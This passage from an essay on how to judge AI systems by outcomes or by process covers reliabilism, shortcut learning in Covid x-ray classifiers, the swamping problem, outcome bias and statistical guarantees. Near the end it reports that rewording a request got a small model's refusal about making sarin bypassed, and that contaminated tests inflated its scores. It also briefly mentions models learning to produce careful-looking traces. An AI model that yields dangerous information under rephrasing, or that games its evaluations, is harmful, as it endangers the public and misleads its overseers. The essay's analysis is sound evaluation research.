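Buijsman limits the range of cases by the content of the output and by similarity to the actual input. If the model reports a hammer, the evaluator should count cases where it reports a hammer and cases where it misses one. This matters because accuracy varies with content. Wong and colleagues found in 2021 that vision models recognised teapots, cats and hammers well, but screens and printers badly. The inputs should also differ from the actual one only in plausible ways. A face may have a different nose, for example, but not a third eye. Programs that guessed gender from photographs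 were about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group with the lowest accuracy. On Buijsman's account, a user may be justified in believing such a program about a white man's face but not about someone else's. He adds that the local reliability must not be an accident, but leaves it to later work to explain what "accident" means.

Another option is to count the cases that are normal for the system, but "normal" is hard to define. It can't just mean similar to the training data, because developers may have left out ordinary cases, such as stop signs with bits of tape on them. The designers' intentions aren't a reliable guide either, since designers can be too ambitious or underestimate what they have built. Buijsman mentions GPT-3, an early large language model whose range of abilities surprised its makers.

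His own proposal needs a measure of similarity. One that he cites takes the difference between two cases on each variable, divides it by that variable's typical spread (its median absolute deviation), and adds up the results. Suppose the spread is 10 years for age and £10,000 for income. Two loan applicants who differ by 5 years and £5,000 are then 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit apart. This is sensible for a short form, but harder to apply to a photograph, whose variables are pixels. Shifting a detailed photograph slightly to one side can change most of the pixel values without changing what it shows. Adding "not" to a sentence changes few letters but reverses the meaning.

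Whether the model counts as reliable can also depend on how similarity is measured. If similarity means similar brightness and contrast, the nearest neighbours of a scan from the older machine will probably be other scans from that machine, and the model's local reliability will be about 65%. If it means that the patients are of similar age and have similar injuries, the neighbours may come from both machines in the usual proportions, and the figure will be closer to 95%. Both measures look reasonable, so choosing between them raises the generality problem again.

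Buijsman insists that nobody should choose the range of cases to fit a process's successes. Otherwise, someone who always adds when asked to multiply would count as reliable about 2 × 2. The rule is sound, but an evaluator needs to look at some errors to learn which differences between cases matter. The evaluator can reasonably use one batch of results to find those differences and a fresh batch to measure the success rates.

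His account also suits the doctor, who is judging a single output, better than it suits managers deciding whether to buy the model. The managers need to know how often each kind of scan will occur.

### When the model or the world changes

The hospital's 95% reflects a period in which one scan in ten came from the older machine. If the older machine later takes half the scans, and its success rate really is 65%, the expected overall rate falls to about 82% with no change to the model. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes other ways cases can come to differ from those a model learned from. A hospital may replace its record-keeping software, wealthier people may move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis may lead many more patients to be checked for a rare disease. Similarly, fraud-detection programs had learned to treat sudden purchases of garden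 equipment as suspicious, but during the covid-19 pandemic many honest customers began making them.

Developers often respond by updating the model, which changes the computation itself. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same details for two similar patients, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. Two hospitals that started with identical copies can also get different diagnoses if they update them separately. The newer version isn't always better, since extra training data sometimes lowers accuracy.

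An update can change which cases a model gets wrong without changing its average score. A new version might correct all ten of the old one's errors on the 200 scans and make ten new ones, which would leave the score at 95%. Doctors who had learned when to distrust the old version would now be checking the wrong scans. Hatherley reports that updates have sharply reduced the performance of people working with models, until the users adjusted. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers and changes it without notice, doctors may keep quoting a success rate that was measured on a different process.

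Epistemologists also disagree about the period over which to measure reliability. *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* (2019) discusses Matthew Frise's argument that reliabilists have no principled way to choose the period, and disputes his claim that this is a new reason to reject their theory. In practice, an update to an AI system is an obvious point to start measuring again. Gradual changes in patients or equipment have no such point, so a hospital has to keep checking recent results.

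An evaluator who reports a success rate should therefore state the model's version, the setting and the range of cases. The setting includes the instructions, tools and adjustable options, and the people who interpret the output if they are part of what is being rated. For the range, the evaluator should state the kinds of case, the dates and how the cases were selected, preferably by a rule fixed before anyone saw the results. For the hospital, the evaluator might name the version and its settings, give the months when the scans took place, and list 177 correct out of 180 for the newer machine and 13 out of 20 for the older one.

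## Successes that depend on luck

*The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells an example from Bertrand Russell. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon, and it is noon, but the clock broke exactly twelve hours earlier and would have read noon whatever the time was. Her belief is true, and she has good reason for it because clocks are usually right, but few people would say that she knows the time. The example raises a difficulty for judging an output by the success rate of the process behind it, because reading a clock is a reliable way to tell the time, but she was right only by luck.

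Gettier (1963) used cases of this kind in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* to argue against the view that knowledge is justified true belief. He assumed that a justified belief can be false, and that someone who validly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is also justified in believing the conclusion. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. This conclusion is justified, but it is true only because Smith himself will get the job and happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, which he never counted.

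A language model can succeed in much the same way. If it makes two mistakes in a calculation and they cancel out, the final answer is right and the model gets full marks on an outcome metric. This is a *lucky success*, a correct result that the process could easily have failed to produce.

### Modal safety and aptness

Many philosophers have tried to rule out luck by requiring that a belief be *modally safe* to count as knowledge, which means that it could not easily have been false. (The term has nothing to do with AI safety.) To apply the condition, one imagines very similar situations in which the person forms the belief in the same way, and asks whether it is still true. The belief about the clock fails because she could easily have looked five minutes later, when it would have been false.

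Defenders of the condition disagree about how much error it allows. Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false belief in any close situation. Duncan Pritchard allows a few, but not in the closest situations. He points out that luck comes in degrees. Someone is lucky if a sniper's bullet misses by a metre and luckier if it misses by a centimetre, since less would have had to change for it to hit.

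A correct guess in mathematics, such as that 7 × 8 is 56, could not have been false, and neither could the theorem in Goldman's counterexample. Pritchard therefore also counts other beliefs the person might have formed in the same way, such as that 7 × 8 is 54. Some of Williamson's versions do this too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates these versions with Pat, who believes whatever she reads on cards she draws from a hat. One card says that oranges are fruits and another that America is a province of Australia. Her belief about oranges is unsafe, because she could easily have drawn the other card and believed it.

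An evaluator needs this broader version, since a model that guesses is much like Pat. But the version is too strict if it allows no errors at all. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly once in a thousand attempts. The attempts are as similar to each other as they could be, so the 999 correct answers would all count as unsafe. It makes more sense to tolerate rare errors, but then someone has to decide how rare. There is also no independent measure of which situations are close. Williamson thinks we settle that partly by asking whether the person knows, so he doesn't offer safety as a test to apply mechanically.

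Sosa later developed a different idea, which concerns why an attempt succeeded. A review of his book *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates it with an archer. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows competence, and *apt* if it hits because of that competence. Suppose a skilled archer shoots well, but one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt.

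*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies Sosa's distinction to language models. In one experiment, a model recommended ways to make programs run faster. For a program called jacobi-2d, it suggested vectorisation (performing an operation on several numbers at once) and explained that this would reduce delays in fetching data from slow memory. The program did run faster, but for a different reason. Chacón Sartori regards such successes as accurate but not apt.

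The wrong explanation isn't enough to show this. Chacón Sartori himself suggests that the model did well in this field because it had learned sound rules of thumb in training. If so, its recommendation may have come from competence even though its explanation was false, just as a good mechanic can be wrong about why a repair works. A better test would be to give the model similar programs that vectorisation doesn't help and see whether it still recommends vectorisation.

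### The Covid x-ray classifier

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect the disease in chest x-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to find out what the networks relied on.

The University of Washington researchers took their Covid-negative images from a collection of 112,120 x-rays released by the US National Institutes of Health, all from one hospital. The positive images came from a collection of 408 that other researchers had gathered from scientific articles and websites. Anything that distinguished the two collections therefore also predicted the diagnosis. The researchers' department, the Allen School (2021), explains in a news article that a network can then succeed by recognising the source of an image without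 learning anything about the disease.

The networks did very well on new images from the same two sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on x-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked whether something other than the sources could explain the drop. Simpler networks also showed the drop, so the model's complexity didn't cause it. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid in it, so it wasn't caused by Spanish patients who had the virus without visible signs.

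To see what the networks were using, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as one would hope, but they also highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The markers differed in style between the two sources, and only the positive source had the arrows. Patients' shoulders also tended to be at the very top of the positive images and slightly lower in the negative ones. Each of these was a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test data but doesn't make it right.

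A highlighted region only suggests what the model relies on, so the researchers altered some images. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative x-ray and, for comparison, swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The new marker raised the negative image's log odds of Covid by 13.85, more than all but a few of the random patches did. An increase of that size would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against Covid into about 1,000 to 1 in favour, with no change to the lungs. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57, which multiplies the odds by about 700. These figures are for individual images, so they show how large the effect can be but not its average size.

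Testing at a new hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both the American and the Spanish collections, and the difference in positioning appeared in both. Some of the performance that remained in Spain may therefore have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, since half of the performance had already been lost in Spain, but they didn't measure the share directly.

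Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later paper on Covid x-rays, reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. The curated datasets may still contain other shortcuts. As for harm, DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the models his team studied was probably "rare or nonexistent".

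### Does trust require knowledge?

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, uses the x-ray classifier to argue that a high success rate isn't enough for trust. He defines trusting an algorithm as treating its output as sufficient for belief, so that one can stop inquiring and act on it. He claims such trust is appropriate only if the user is in a position to know that the output is correct. Knowledge requires modal safety, and a process can usually be right without its individual outputs being safe.

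Vandenburgh supports the link between trust and knowledge with a familiar legal example. A bus has caused a crash in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. Someone who blamed Blue Bus for every such crash would be right about 80% of the time, but a court shouldn't hold the company liable on that evidence alone. It should look for a witness, because the company's share of the buses has no direct connection with this crash. Vandenburgh thinks some accurate models offer the same kind of evidence. For example, if only 2% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 98% of the time.

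Trust may not always require knowledge. A doctor may sensibly start antibiotics when an infection is only likely, and people take umbrellas without knowing that it will rain. Vandenburgh could answer that they treat a prediction as one factor in a decision, which falls short of full trust. But then many users of AI systems don't need full trust. His argument is more persuasive when a system decides alone, or when the person affected is entitled to more than a decision that is probably right, as a defendant is. The example of the program that calls everyone healthy adds little to his argument, because a reliabilist who counts missed cases separately would also reject that program.

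Reliabilists can also reply that relying on the wrong features matters only if it lowers accuracy in use, and that evaluators should measure that accuracy. One of Vandenburgh's examples is a classifier that tells gulls from warblers partly by whether there is water in the background. Suppose it is right about 95% of the birds on a particular coast. A birdwatcher who knows that figure and uses the classifier only there should expect the same number of errors whether or not she learns that it relies on the water.

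This reply seems right, but only if the cases won't change and somebody has measured accuracy on them. Even then, knowing about the water would help her, because she could check the answers about gulls on dry land.

A shortcut can also mislead users without making the model less accurate. DeGrave's example, in the Allen School article, is a system that judges from an x-ray that the patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have Covid. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are elderly, that 40% of the elderly and 10% of the others have Covid, and that the model flags only the elderly. It flags 80% of patients with Covid and 40% of those without. A doctor who knows her patient is elderly should already put the chance of Covid at 40%. If she treats the flag as new evidence from the lungs, she will double the odds and arrive at about 57%, though the right figure is still 40%. A reliabilist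 can accept this by evaluating the doctor and the model together, but testing the model alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

Using an irrelevant feature isn't always a fault, as Vandenburgh shows with a small calculation. A program has to say whether x is 0 or 1. It also receives y, which is 0 or 1 and is irrelevant to the question. It computes z = x + 0.3xy and answers that x is 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x is 0, z is 0 whatever y is. When x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3, depending on y. So the program is always right and changing y never changes its answer, although a tool for explaining its output could correctly report that y affected the calculation. An evaluator who finds a model using an irrelevant feature should therefore check whether changing that feature can change the answer. A shift of 13.85 in the log odds would be enough to reverse most diagnoses.

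### Sound processes in bad environments

Luck can also come from a person's surroundings. In an example from Alvin Goldman, a man drives through an area full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns. He happens to look at one of the few real barns and correctly believes it is a barn. Nothing is wrong with his eyesight or the features he relies on. But he could easily have looked at a fake and believed the same thing, so his belief is unsafe.

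He arguably succeeded through his competence at recognising barns, in which case his belief was apt but unsafe. An answer can also be safe without being apt. Suppose a program is bad at addition, but a hidden second program corrects every mistake before anyone sees it. The answers users see are safe, but not because the first program is competent at addition.

Vandenburgh gives a medical version of the barn case. A detector distinguishes Covid patients from healthy ones but also reports Covid when the patient has SARS, a related disease. If a hospital has 200 Covid patients for every SARS patient, about one in 200 positive reports will be wrong for this reason. If it has equal numbers of each, half will be wrong. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as close when its probability exceeds some threshold. A correct diagnosis from the same detector could then be safe where SARS is rare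 and unsafe where it is common.

Defined this way, modal safety is hard to distinguish from a high success rate over the right local cases, which Buijsman's form of reliabilism already requires. In the bus example, if Blue Bus ran 99.99% of the city's buses, the chance that another company was responsible would presumably fall below the threshold. The belief would then be safe, although the evidence would still be just as statistical. So a lack of safety can't fully explain why statistical evidence seems inadequate.

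The threshold does give sensible results for deliberate attacks. Researchers have changed a classifier's answer by altering a single pixel. Vandenburgh thinks such attacks undermine knowledge only where someone is likely to attempt them. A mule painted with stripes could fool zoo visitors, but they can still know they are looking at a zebra if nobody plays such tricks there. A hospital might therefore deal with the danger by controlling who can alter its images, without making the classifier harder to fool.

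### Four kinds of luck in a test

A good test result can depend on luck in the sampled run, the choice of questions, the environment, or which model training happened to produce. More testing helps with some of these much more than others.

Luck in the run affects systems like B, whose answers vary from one sitting to the next. Averaging scores over repeated sittings reduces this effect. If B has a 0.9 chance of answering each question correctly, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3 points, but its average score over 25 independent sittings has a standard deviation of only 0.6 points.

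Repeating the same questions doesn't reduce the luck involved in choosing them. System A may be able to solve only 80% of all questions of that type, and the evaluator may have happened to choose ones that suited it. Adding new questions reduces this luck. For a system that can solve 80% of them, the standard deviation of the score is 4 percentage points on 100 random questions and 0.8 on 2,500. Grote and colleagues stress that an unlucky sample is still possible but becomes less probable as the sample grows.

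Even a huge number of new questions may not remove luck in the environment. If question length predicts the answer throughout the evaluator's source of questions, System C will keep scoring well. The x-ray networks likewise did well on new images from the sources they were trained on. Testing on a different source helps only if the shortcut no longer predicts the answer there. An evaluator can alter cases to break this link, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but has to suspect the shortcut first. According to Grote and colleagues, outside the textbook examples it is often hard to tell whether relying on a statistical relationship will make a model more or less robust.

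Training involves chance, so the same instructions can produce different models. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and his co-authors created and audited hundreds of models to allow for this variation. Testing one model more thoroughly shows how good that model is, but not how good another model trained from the same instructions would be, even if both would get the same test score. To learn that, developers have to train several models and test them all. A hospital that keeps one fixed model needn't worry that its developers were lucky to get it, but it should worry if the supplier regularly retrains the model, because the next version may be worse.

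### Competence without beliefs

In Vandenburgh's argument, the user's beliefs have to be modally safe, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have beliefs. Aptness, however, depends on the competence of whoever or whatever makes the attempt. Someone might object that a language model can't be competent if it has no beliefs and isn't trying to do anything.

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) show in *Defining Knowledge* that whether a language model counts as believing or knowing something depends heavily on the definition used. Under their simplest definition, a model believes a statement if it assigns it high confidence compared with the alternatives. A stricter definition also requires the model to believe everything that follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it, a standard few people would meet. Theories that define knowledge through intellectual virtue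 are harder to apply. Fierro and colleagues interpret them as requiring the cause of the model's belief to be "motivated only by truthfulness", and they consider it an open question how to test for this.

They find distinguishing between recalling a fact and guessing it more promising. They cite Biran and colleagues, who set aside facts that a model predicts correctly even without the critical parts of the input. For example, if a model still answers "Berlin" when the country's name is removed from a question about the capital of Germany, its correct answer to the full question may have been a guess. An evaluator can run this test without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

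Chacón Sartori also defines his terms by function. He calls an explanation grounded if the mechanism it describes matches the changes that researchers measure, whatever the model's inner life may be. Similarly, we can call a system competent at a task, over a stated range of cases, if it keeps giving correct answers when incidental features change and changes its answer when the relevant ones do. A thermometer would have a modest competence by this definition. We may admire an archer partly for trying to hit the target. Perhaps nobody should admire a thermometer or a classifier that way, but a person can decide whether to rely on one without settling that question.

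## Whether the process matters once the outcome is good

Suppose a model gives a patient the right diagnosis, but partly by luck. The patient still gets the right treatment, so it isn't obvious that the luck makes the diagnosis any worse. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski makes a similar point about espresso machines. People want a reliable one because it usually makes good espresso, but a good cup tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine.

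Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of being right seems to swamp any value in having got there reliably. They raise it as an objection to reliabilist theories of knowledge. Olsson (2009), in *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem*, sets out the argument in three steps:

1. Knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable process.
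2. If a belief is true, coming from a reliable process doesn't make it more valuable.
3. So knowledge is no more valuable than true belief from an unreliable process.

Philosophers who find this conclusion unacceptable usually reject the definition of knowledge in step 1, but step 2 matters more for evaluating AI systems. Step 2 rests on veritism, the view that all that matters in inquiry is acquiring true beliefs. If veritism is right, reliability is valuable only as a sign of truth, so it adds no value to a belief that is already true. Olsson discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, in which someone who wants chocolate has an accurate list of shops that sell it. A list of shops that both sell chocolate and are likely to sell it would be no more useful to that person.

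By the same argument, an evaluator who has checked a model's answer shouldn't give it extra marks for having come from a reliable model. That seems right for judging the answer, but the argument only applies when somebody has checked. A doctor who can't check a model's diagnosis still needs to know how reliable the model is.

### Reliability and the next answer

Alvin Goldman and Olsson accept steps 1 and 2 but deny that the conclusion follows. Someone who reached a true belief by a reliable process can usually use that process again, so they are likely to form more true beliefs later.

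Olsson imagines a traveller on the way to Larissa, the city in Plato's discussion of why knowledge is better than correct opinion. The road has three junctions. At the first, a local man correctly says to go right and offers to come along as a guide. Suppose each junction offers two roads. If the man was guessing and keeps guessing, he has a one in four chance of getting the other two junctions right. If he is right 95% of the time at each, his chance is about 90%. A traveller who learned that the first answer was a guess would have good reason to look for another guide, even though the answer was correct.

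This reply depends on four conditions: the same kinds of problem recur, a method that someone has used once remains available, people reuse methods that seem to have worked, and reliable methods stay reliable. Olsson claims only that these conditions normally hold, but an evaluator can check whether they hold for a given AI system. A person who needs only one letter translated gains nothing from the translation model's later successes, while a company that translates letters every day gains a good deal unless the supplier withdraws the model or makes it worse.

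Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, objects that the reply relies on regularities that might not have held. The objection is serious if, as Kvanvig thinks, knowledge must always be more valuable than true belief. It matters less to someone evaluating a particular model, who can find out whether the regularities hold for that model.

Olsson concedes, as part of his reply with Goldman, that a true belief does not become more valuable by coming from a reliable process. The extra value lies in having the process, because it makes further successes likely. So a correct answer deserves the same mark whether or not the model that gave it is reliable, but a reliable model deserves a better rating than an unreliable one. This supports the evidential reading, and how much knowing about the process improves a prediction depends on what the record of outcomes already shows.

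Others have looked for value in the belief itself. Goldberg, in *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping Problem*, appeals to how reliably formed beliefs would fare in other possible situations. Zagzebski could answer that a good cup of espresso tastes just as good even if it could easily have been bad. Goldman and Olsson suggest that people first value reliable processes for their results and later value them for their own sake. That may well explain why many of us prefer knowledge to a lucky guess, but it doesn't show that the preference is justified, since misers come to value money for its own sake in much the same way.

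### Abilities that depend on the process

Some of the words people apply to AI systems, such as "intelligent", describe how a system produces its answers, so good answers alone may not justify using them. Espresso is different because all we want is the drink.

The standard example is the lookup table in Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could fit into a typed test of fixed length, such as an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends its next line. Nobody could build this machine. Even if a person had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the list would have to cover 10<sup>60</sup> conversations, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. But Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle.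 He concluded that any intelligence in the replies belongs to the programmers, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it.

The machine in Block's example would be perfectly reliable for the length of the test, and somebody who only wanted sensible replies for an hour would have no reason to complain. But it lacks the right kind of process, so the example gives an evaluator a reason to look at the process but no reason to give credit for the process's reliability.

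In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence, for practical testing, as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, allowing for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Suppose two programs started with the same built-in knowledge and now play a board game equally well, but one needed 10 million practice games and the other only 10,000. Chollet's definition favours the second program, although a match between the two would probably end in a draw.

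An evaluator can still use outcomes to measure this kind of intelligence, for example by giving both programs several unfamiliar games and comparing how much practice each needs to reach a set standard. Although the definition concerns how a system acquires its skill, the evaluator needs only the scores and a record of the practice.

### Unfair reasons for a correct decision

People are sometimes entitled to have a decision made in a certain way. Suppose a bank's model refuses a woman a loan because her surname begins with W. She is so deeply in debt that any sensible lender would have refused her, so the decision was correct. She still has a complaint, because the bank owed her a decision based on her finances. Vandenburgh thinks it is reasonable to expect an algorithm that makes important decisions about people to use the features relevant to each case. An algorithm that doesn't may make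 mistakes, and he thinks it can also violate moral expectations about how such decisions should be made.

One could reply that we object to using surnames because it usually leads to mistakes. Surnames don't normally predict who will repay, so a model that uses them will refuse many people who would have repaid. Vandenburgh himself says that much of the moral criticism of algorithms comes from doubts about how well they work.

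To separate unfairness from error, suppose that in some town, through an accident of history, surnames predict default as well as income does. A model that used surnames would then make no more mistakes than one that used income. I doubt that

 this would satisfy people who lost a loan over their names, since a surname has nothing to do with how they handle money. Their objection belongs to the constitutive reading, because it would remain even if the model's predictions were excellent. It isn't an objection to unreliability either. A less accurate decision about the woman's income could be fairer to her than a more accurate one about her name.

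The bank may owe the applicant little more than an apology and a new decision, which would again be a refusal. But an evaluator who looked only at refusals and defaults would not discover that the bank owed her anything.

### Moral worth and moral competence

In one of Kant's examples, a shopkeeper charges everyone a fair price because cheating would be bad for business. He does the right thing, but most people would give him less credit than they would give someone who charged fairly out of honesty. Philosophers say that an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the right reasons.

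In their *Nature* paper, Haas, May and colleagues make a similar distinction in language models between moral performance and moral competence. According to UAB Reporter, they would test for the difference with new moral puzzles, because most published ones appear in models' training data. One example is a case of artificial insemination that makes a father his own half-brother. They would also vary the wording and format, because researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question when the format changed from multiple choice to a short open reply.

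Evaluators should also change the details of each case. Deceiving your spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually acceptable when you are planning a surprise party. A competent model should change its answer when told about the party, but not when only the day of the week changes. All these tests use only the model's answers, so evaluators can look for moral competence without inspecting the computation. Consistent success would be good evidence, but not proof, that a model responds to the right considerations.

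May doesn't think present systems are morally competent, but *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes some of the evidence against them. In that study, leading models wrote checklists of what a good moral analysis of a case should cover. These captured 83–89% of the considerations in human-written checklists and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant considerations. This suggests that models are good at finding considerations, but it doesn't show that they weigh them well or that the considerations they list determine their verdicts.

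Evaluators also need a standard of good moral reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare how models identify, weigh and combine relevant features with how ethicists do. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that a human baseline doesn't suit a world where people hold different values, and proposes testing for structural conditions of competence before deciding which values a model should have. But some moral dilemmas have no agreed answer to score, so evaluators have a practical reason to look at reasoning, as Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) do in *MoReBench*.

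### Outcome bias

People who set out to judge a decision separately from its result often let the result influence them. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania descriptions of 15 medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with heart trouble could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The operation succeeded in one version, and the man died in another.

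The decision was reasonable on those figures. If survivors live to 70 on average, the operation raises the man's expected remaining life from 10 years to 13.8. Baron and Hershey asked the students to rate the quality of the thinking, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

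Across the matched cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher than those that turned out badly. Students rated the success higher in 44% of the pairs, the failure higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. They might have suspected that the physician knew something they didn't, but the gap was still 0.48 in the cases where the patient made the decision. One comparison, about a physician who ordered a worthless test, showed almost no effect.

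Twenty students are a small sample, and each of them saw both versions of a case. Many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, published their analysis plan in advance and repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Successes scored 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than failures, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Even people who said the outcome shouldn't count showed a gap of 0.64, though there were so few of them that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

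Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was more predictable than it was. Baron and Hershey stated the odds to keep hindsight bias out of their results, and Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, treat the two as independent effects. Either bias could mislead a human or machine evaluator who reads a model's trace already knowing that the answer was correct.

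### When a result is good evidence

Judging a decision by its result is a mistake only if the judge already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey accept that when the judge knows less, the result can be a fair clue to what the decision-maker knew or to the odds in similar cases. They add that results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. Results are also especially useful for evaluating a model that has learned to produce careful-looking traces.

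Suppose an evaluator thinks an agent is equally likely to be careful, with a 95% success rate, or careless, with a 60% success rate. If the agent fails a task, the probability that it is careless rises from 50% to 89%. If it succeeds, the probability that it is careful rises only to 61%. An evaluator who already knew the agent was careful would have no reason to change that view after one failure.

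It therefore makes sense to investigate failures, but investigating only failures would miss most of the careless agent's work in this example, because the agent succeeds 60% of the time. Baron and Hershey remark that people don't usually set up a commission of inquiry into a policy that turned out well.

### Moral luck

Results also affect blame. In the 1970s, Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams drew philosophers' attention to what Williams called moral luck. Suppose two drivers neglect to have their brakes checked. One hits and kills a child who runs into the road, while the other gets home safely. Nagel pointed out that we blame the first driver far more, although we believe people deserve blame only for what they can control. Williams added that even a driver who wasn't at fault would, and should, feel a kind of regret about the death that a bystander wouldn't feel.

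Baron and Hershey offer two practical reasons for punishing worse results more severely. It is usually hard to find out what a person knew, and the amount of damage is some indication of how negligent they were. A general rule may also set a clearer precedent. Neither reason applies to judging how good the person's thinking was, so Baron and Hershey asked their students about thinking and not about responsibility.

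An evaluator can rate an AI system separately from the question of who is liable for the harm it causes. If two hospitals use identical copies of a faulty model and a patient dies at only one of them, both copies deserve the same rating, though the hospital where the patient died may owe compensation that the other doesn't.

### What different evaluations need

The reading an evaluator needs depends on the purpose of the evaluation, and a single loan model may be evaluated for several purposes. An accountant who wants to know how much last year's loans earned needs only the record of repayments. A manager choosing a model for next year needs the evidential reading, and should pay for information about the process only if it improves the forecast of who will repay.

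A regulator acting for applicants needs the constitutive reading, because applicants are entitled to relevant reasons however good the forecast is. A researcher checking the seller's claim that the model "understands" personal finance needs it too, because that claim is about how the model reaches its decisions. A court dealing with a wrongful refusal has to consider both how much care the bank took and what the applicant lost.

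The manager and the regulator may prefer different models. In the town where surnames predict default, a model that used both surnames and income might make the best forecasts and still treat applicants unfairly. If an evaluator averaged accuracy and fairness into one score, higher accuracy could offset the unfairness in that score. It would be better to require that models base their decisions on relevant reasons, and then compare accuracy only among the models that do.

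## What a record of good outcomes can prove

The manager choosing next year's loan model can sometimes learn nearly everything she needs from its past results. Information about the model's process would help her more when she can learn less from those results.

### The held-out guarantee

Suppose her staff test the model on 1,000 old loans and it correctly predicts whether the borrower repaid in 900 of them. If a model's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 1,000 randomly chosen cases will fall between 88% and 92% more than 95% of the time. So the manager can expect about 90% accuracy next year without knowing how the model works.

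As with the spam filter's test set, the cases must be fresh and must come from the same distribution as those the model will handle in use. The evaluator must use them only once.

A report on a small Turkish language model, *ufakzeka-1* (2026), describes two tests that overlapped with the model's training data. The developers trained the model on the exact questions of one test and built the other, about refusing dangerous requests, from a template that also appeared in the training data. When they reworded the requests, the model refused one question about making the nerve agent sarin but answered another request for much the same information. The scores had risen as the tests became less informative, and the developers noticed only when they read the transcripts.

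The bank's test fails the condition about distribution. The 1,000 old loans all went to people the bank had already judged safe, and nobody knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the new model has to assess everyone who applies, its accuracy could be well below 90%. Grote and colleagues point out that statistical learning theory provides no guarantee once the distribution changes.

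Using the same test to choose among models tends to inflate the winner's score. Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their errors independently. If a developer gives them the same 100 questions and keeps the best, the winner will score about 95 on average. It is no better than the others, and on 100 new questions it will probably score about 90.

### A record without failures

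The *rule of three* gives a limit on the failure rate when a system passes every test. If the system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the probability of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The rule finds the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Any higher failure rate would have made the clean record even less likely. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

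*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder to surgeons, takes the rule from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can rule out only a death rate above about 10%. The Turkish model's developers at first required 18 passes out of 18 on one of their tests, but a perfect score on 18 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%. They later enlarged their tests to 90 and 200 trials.

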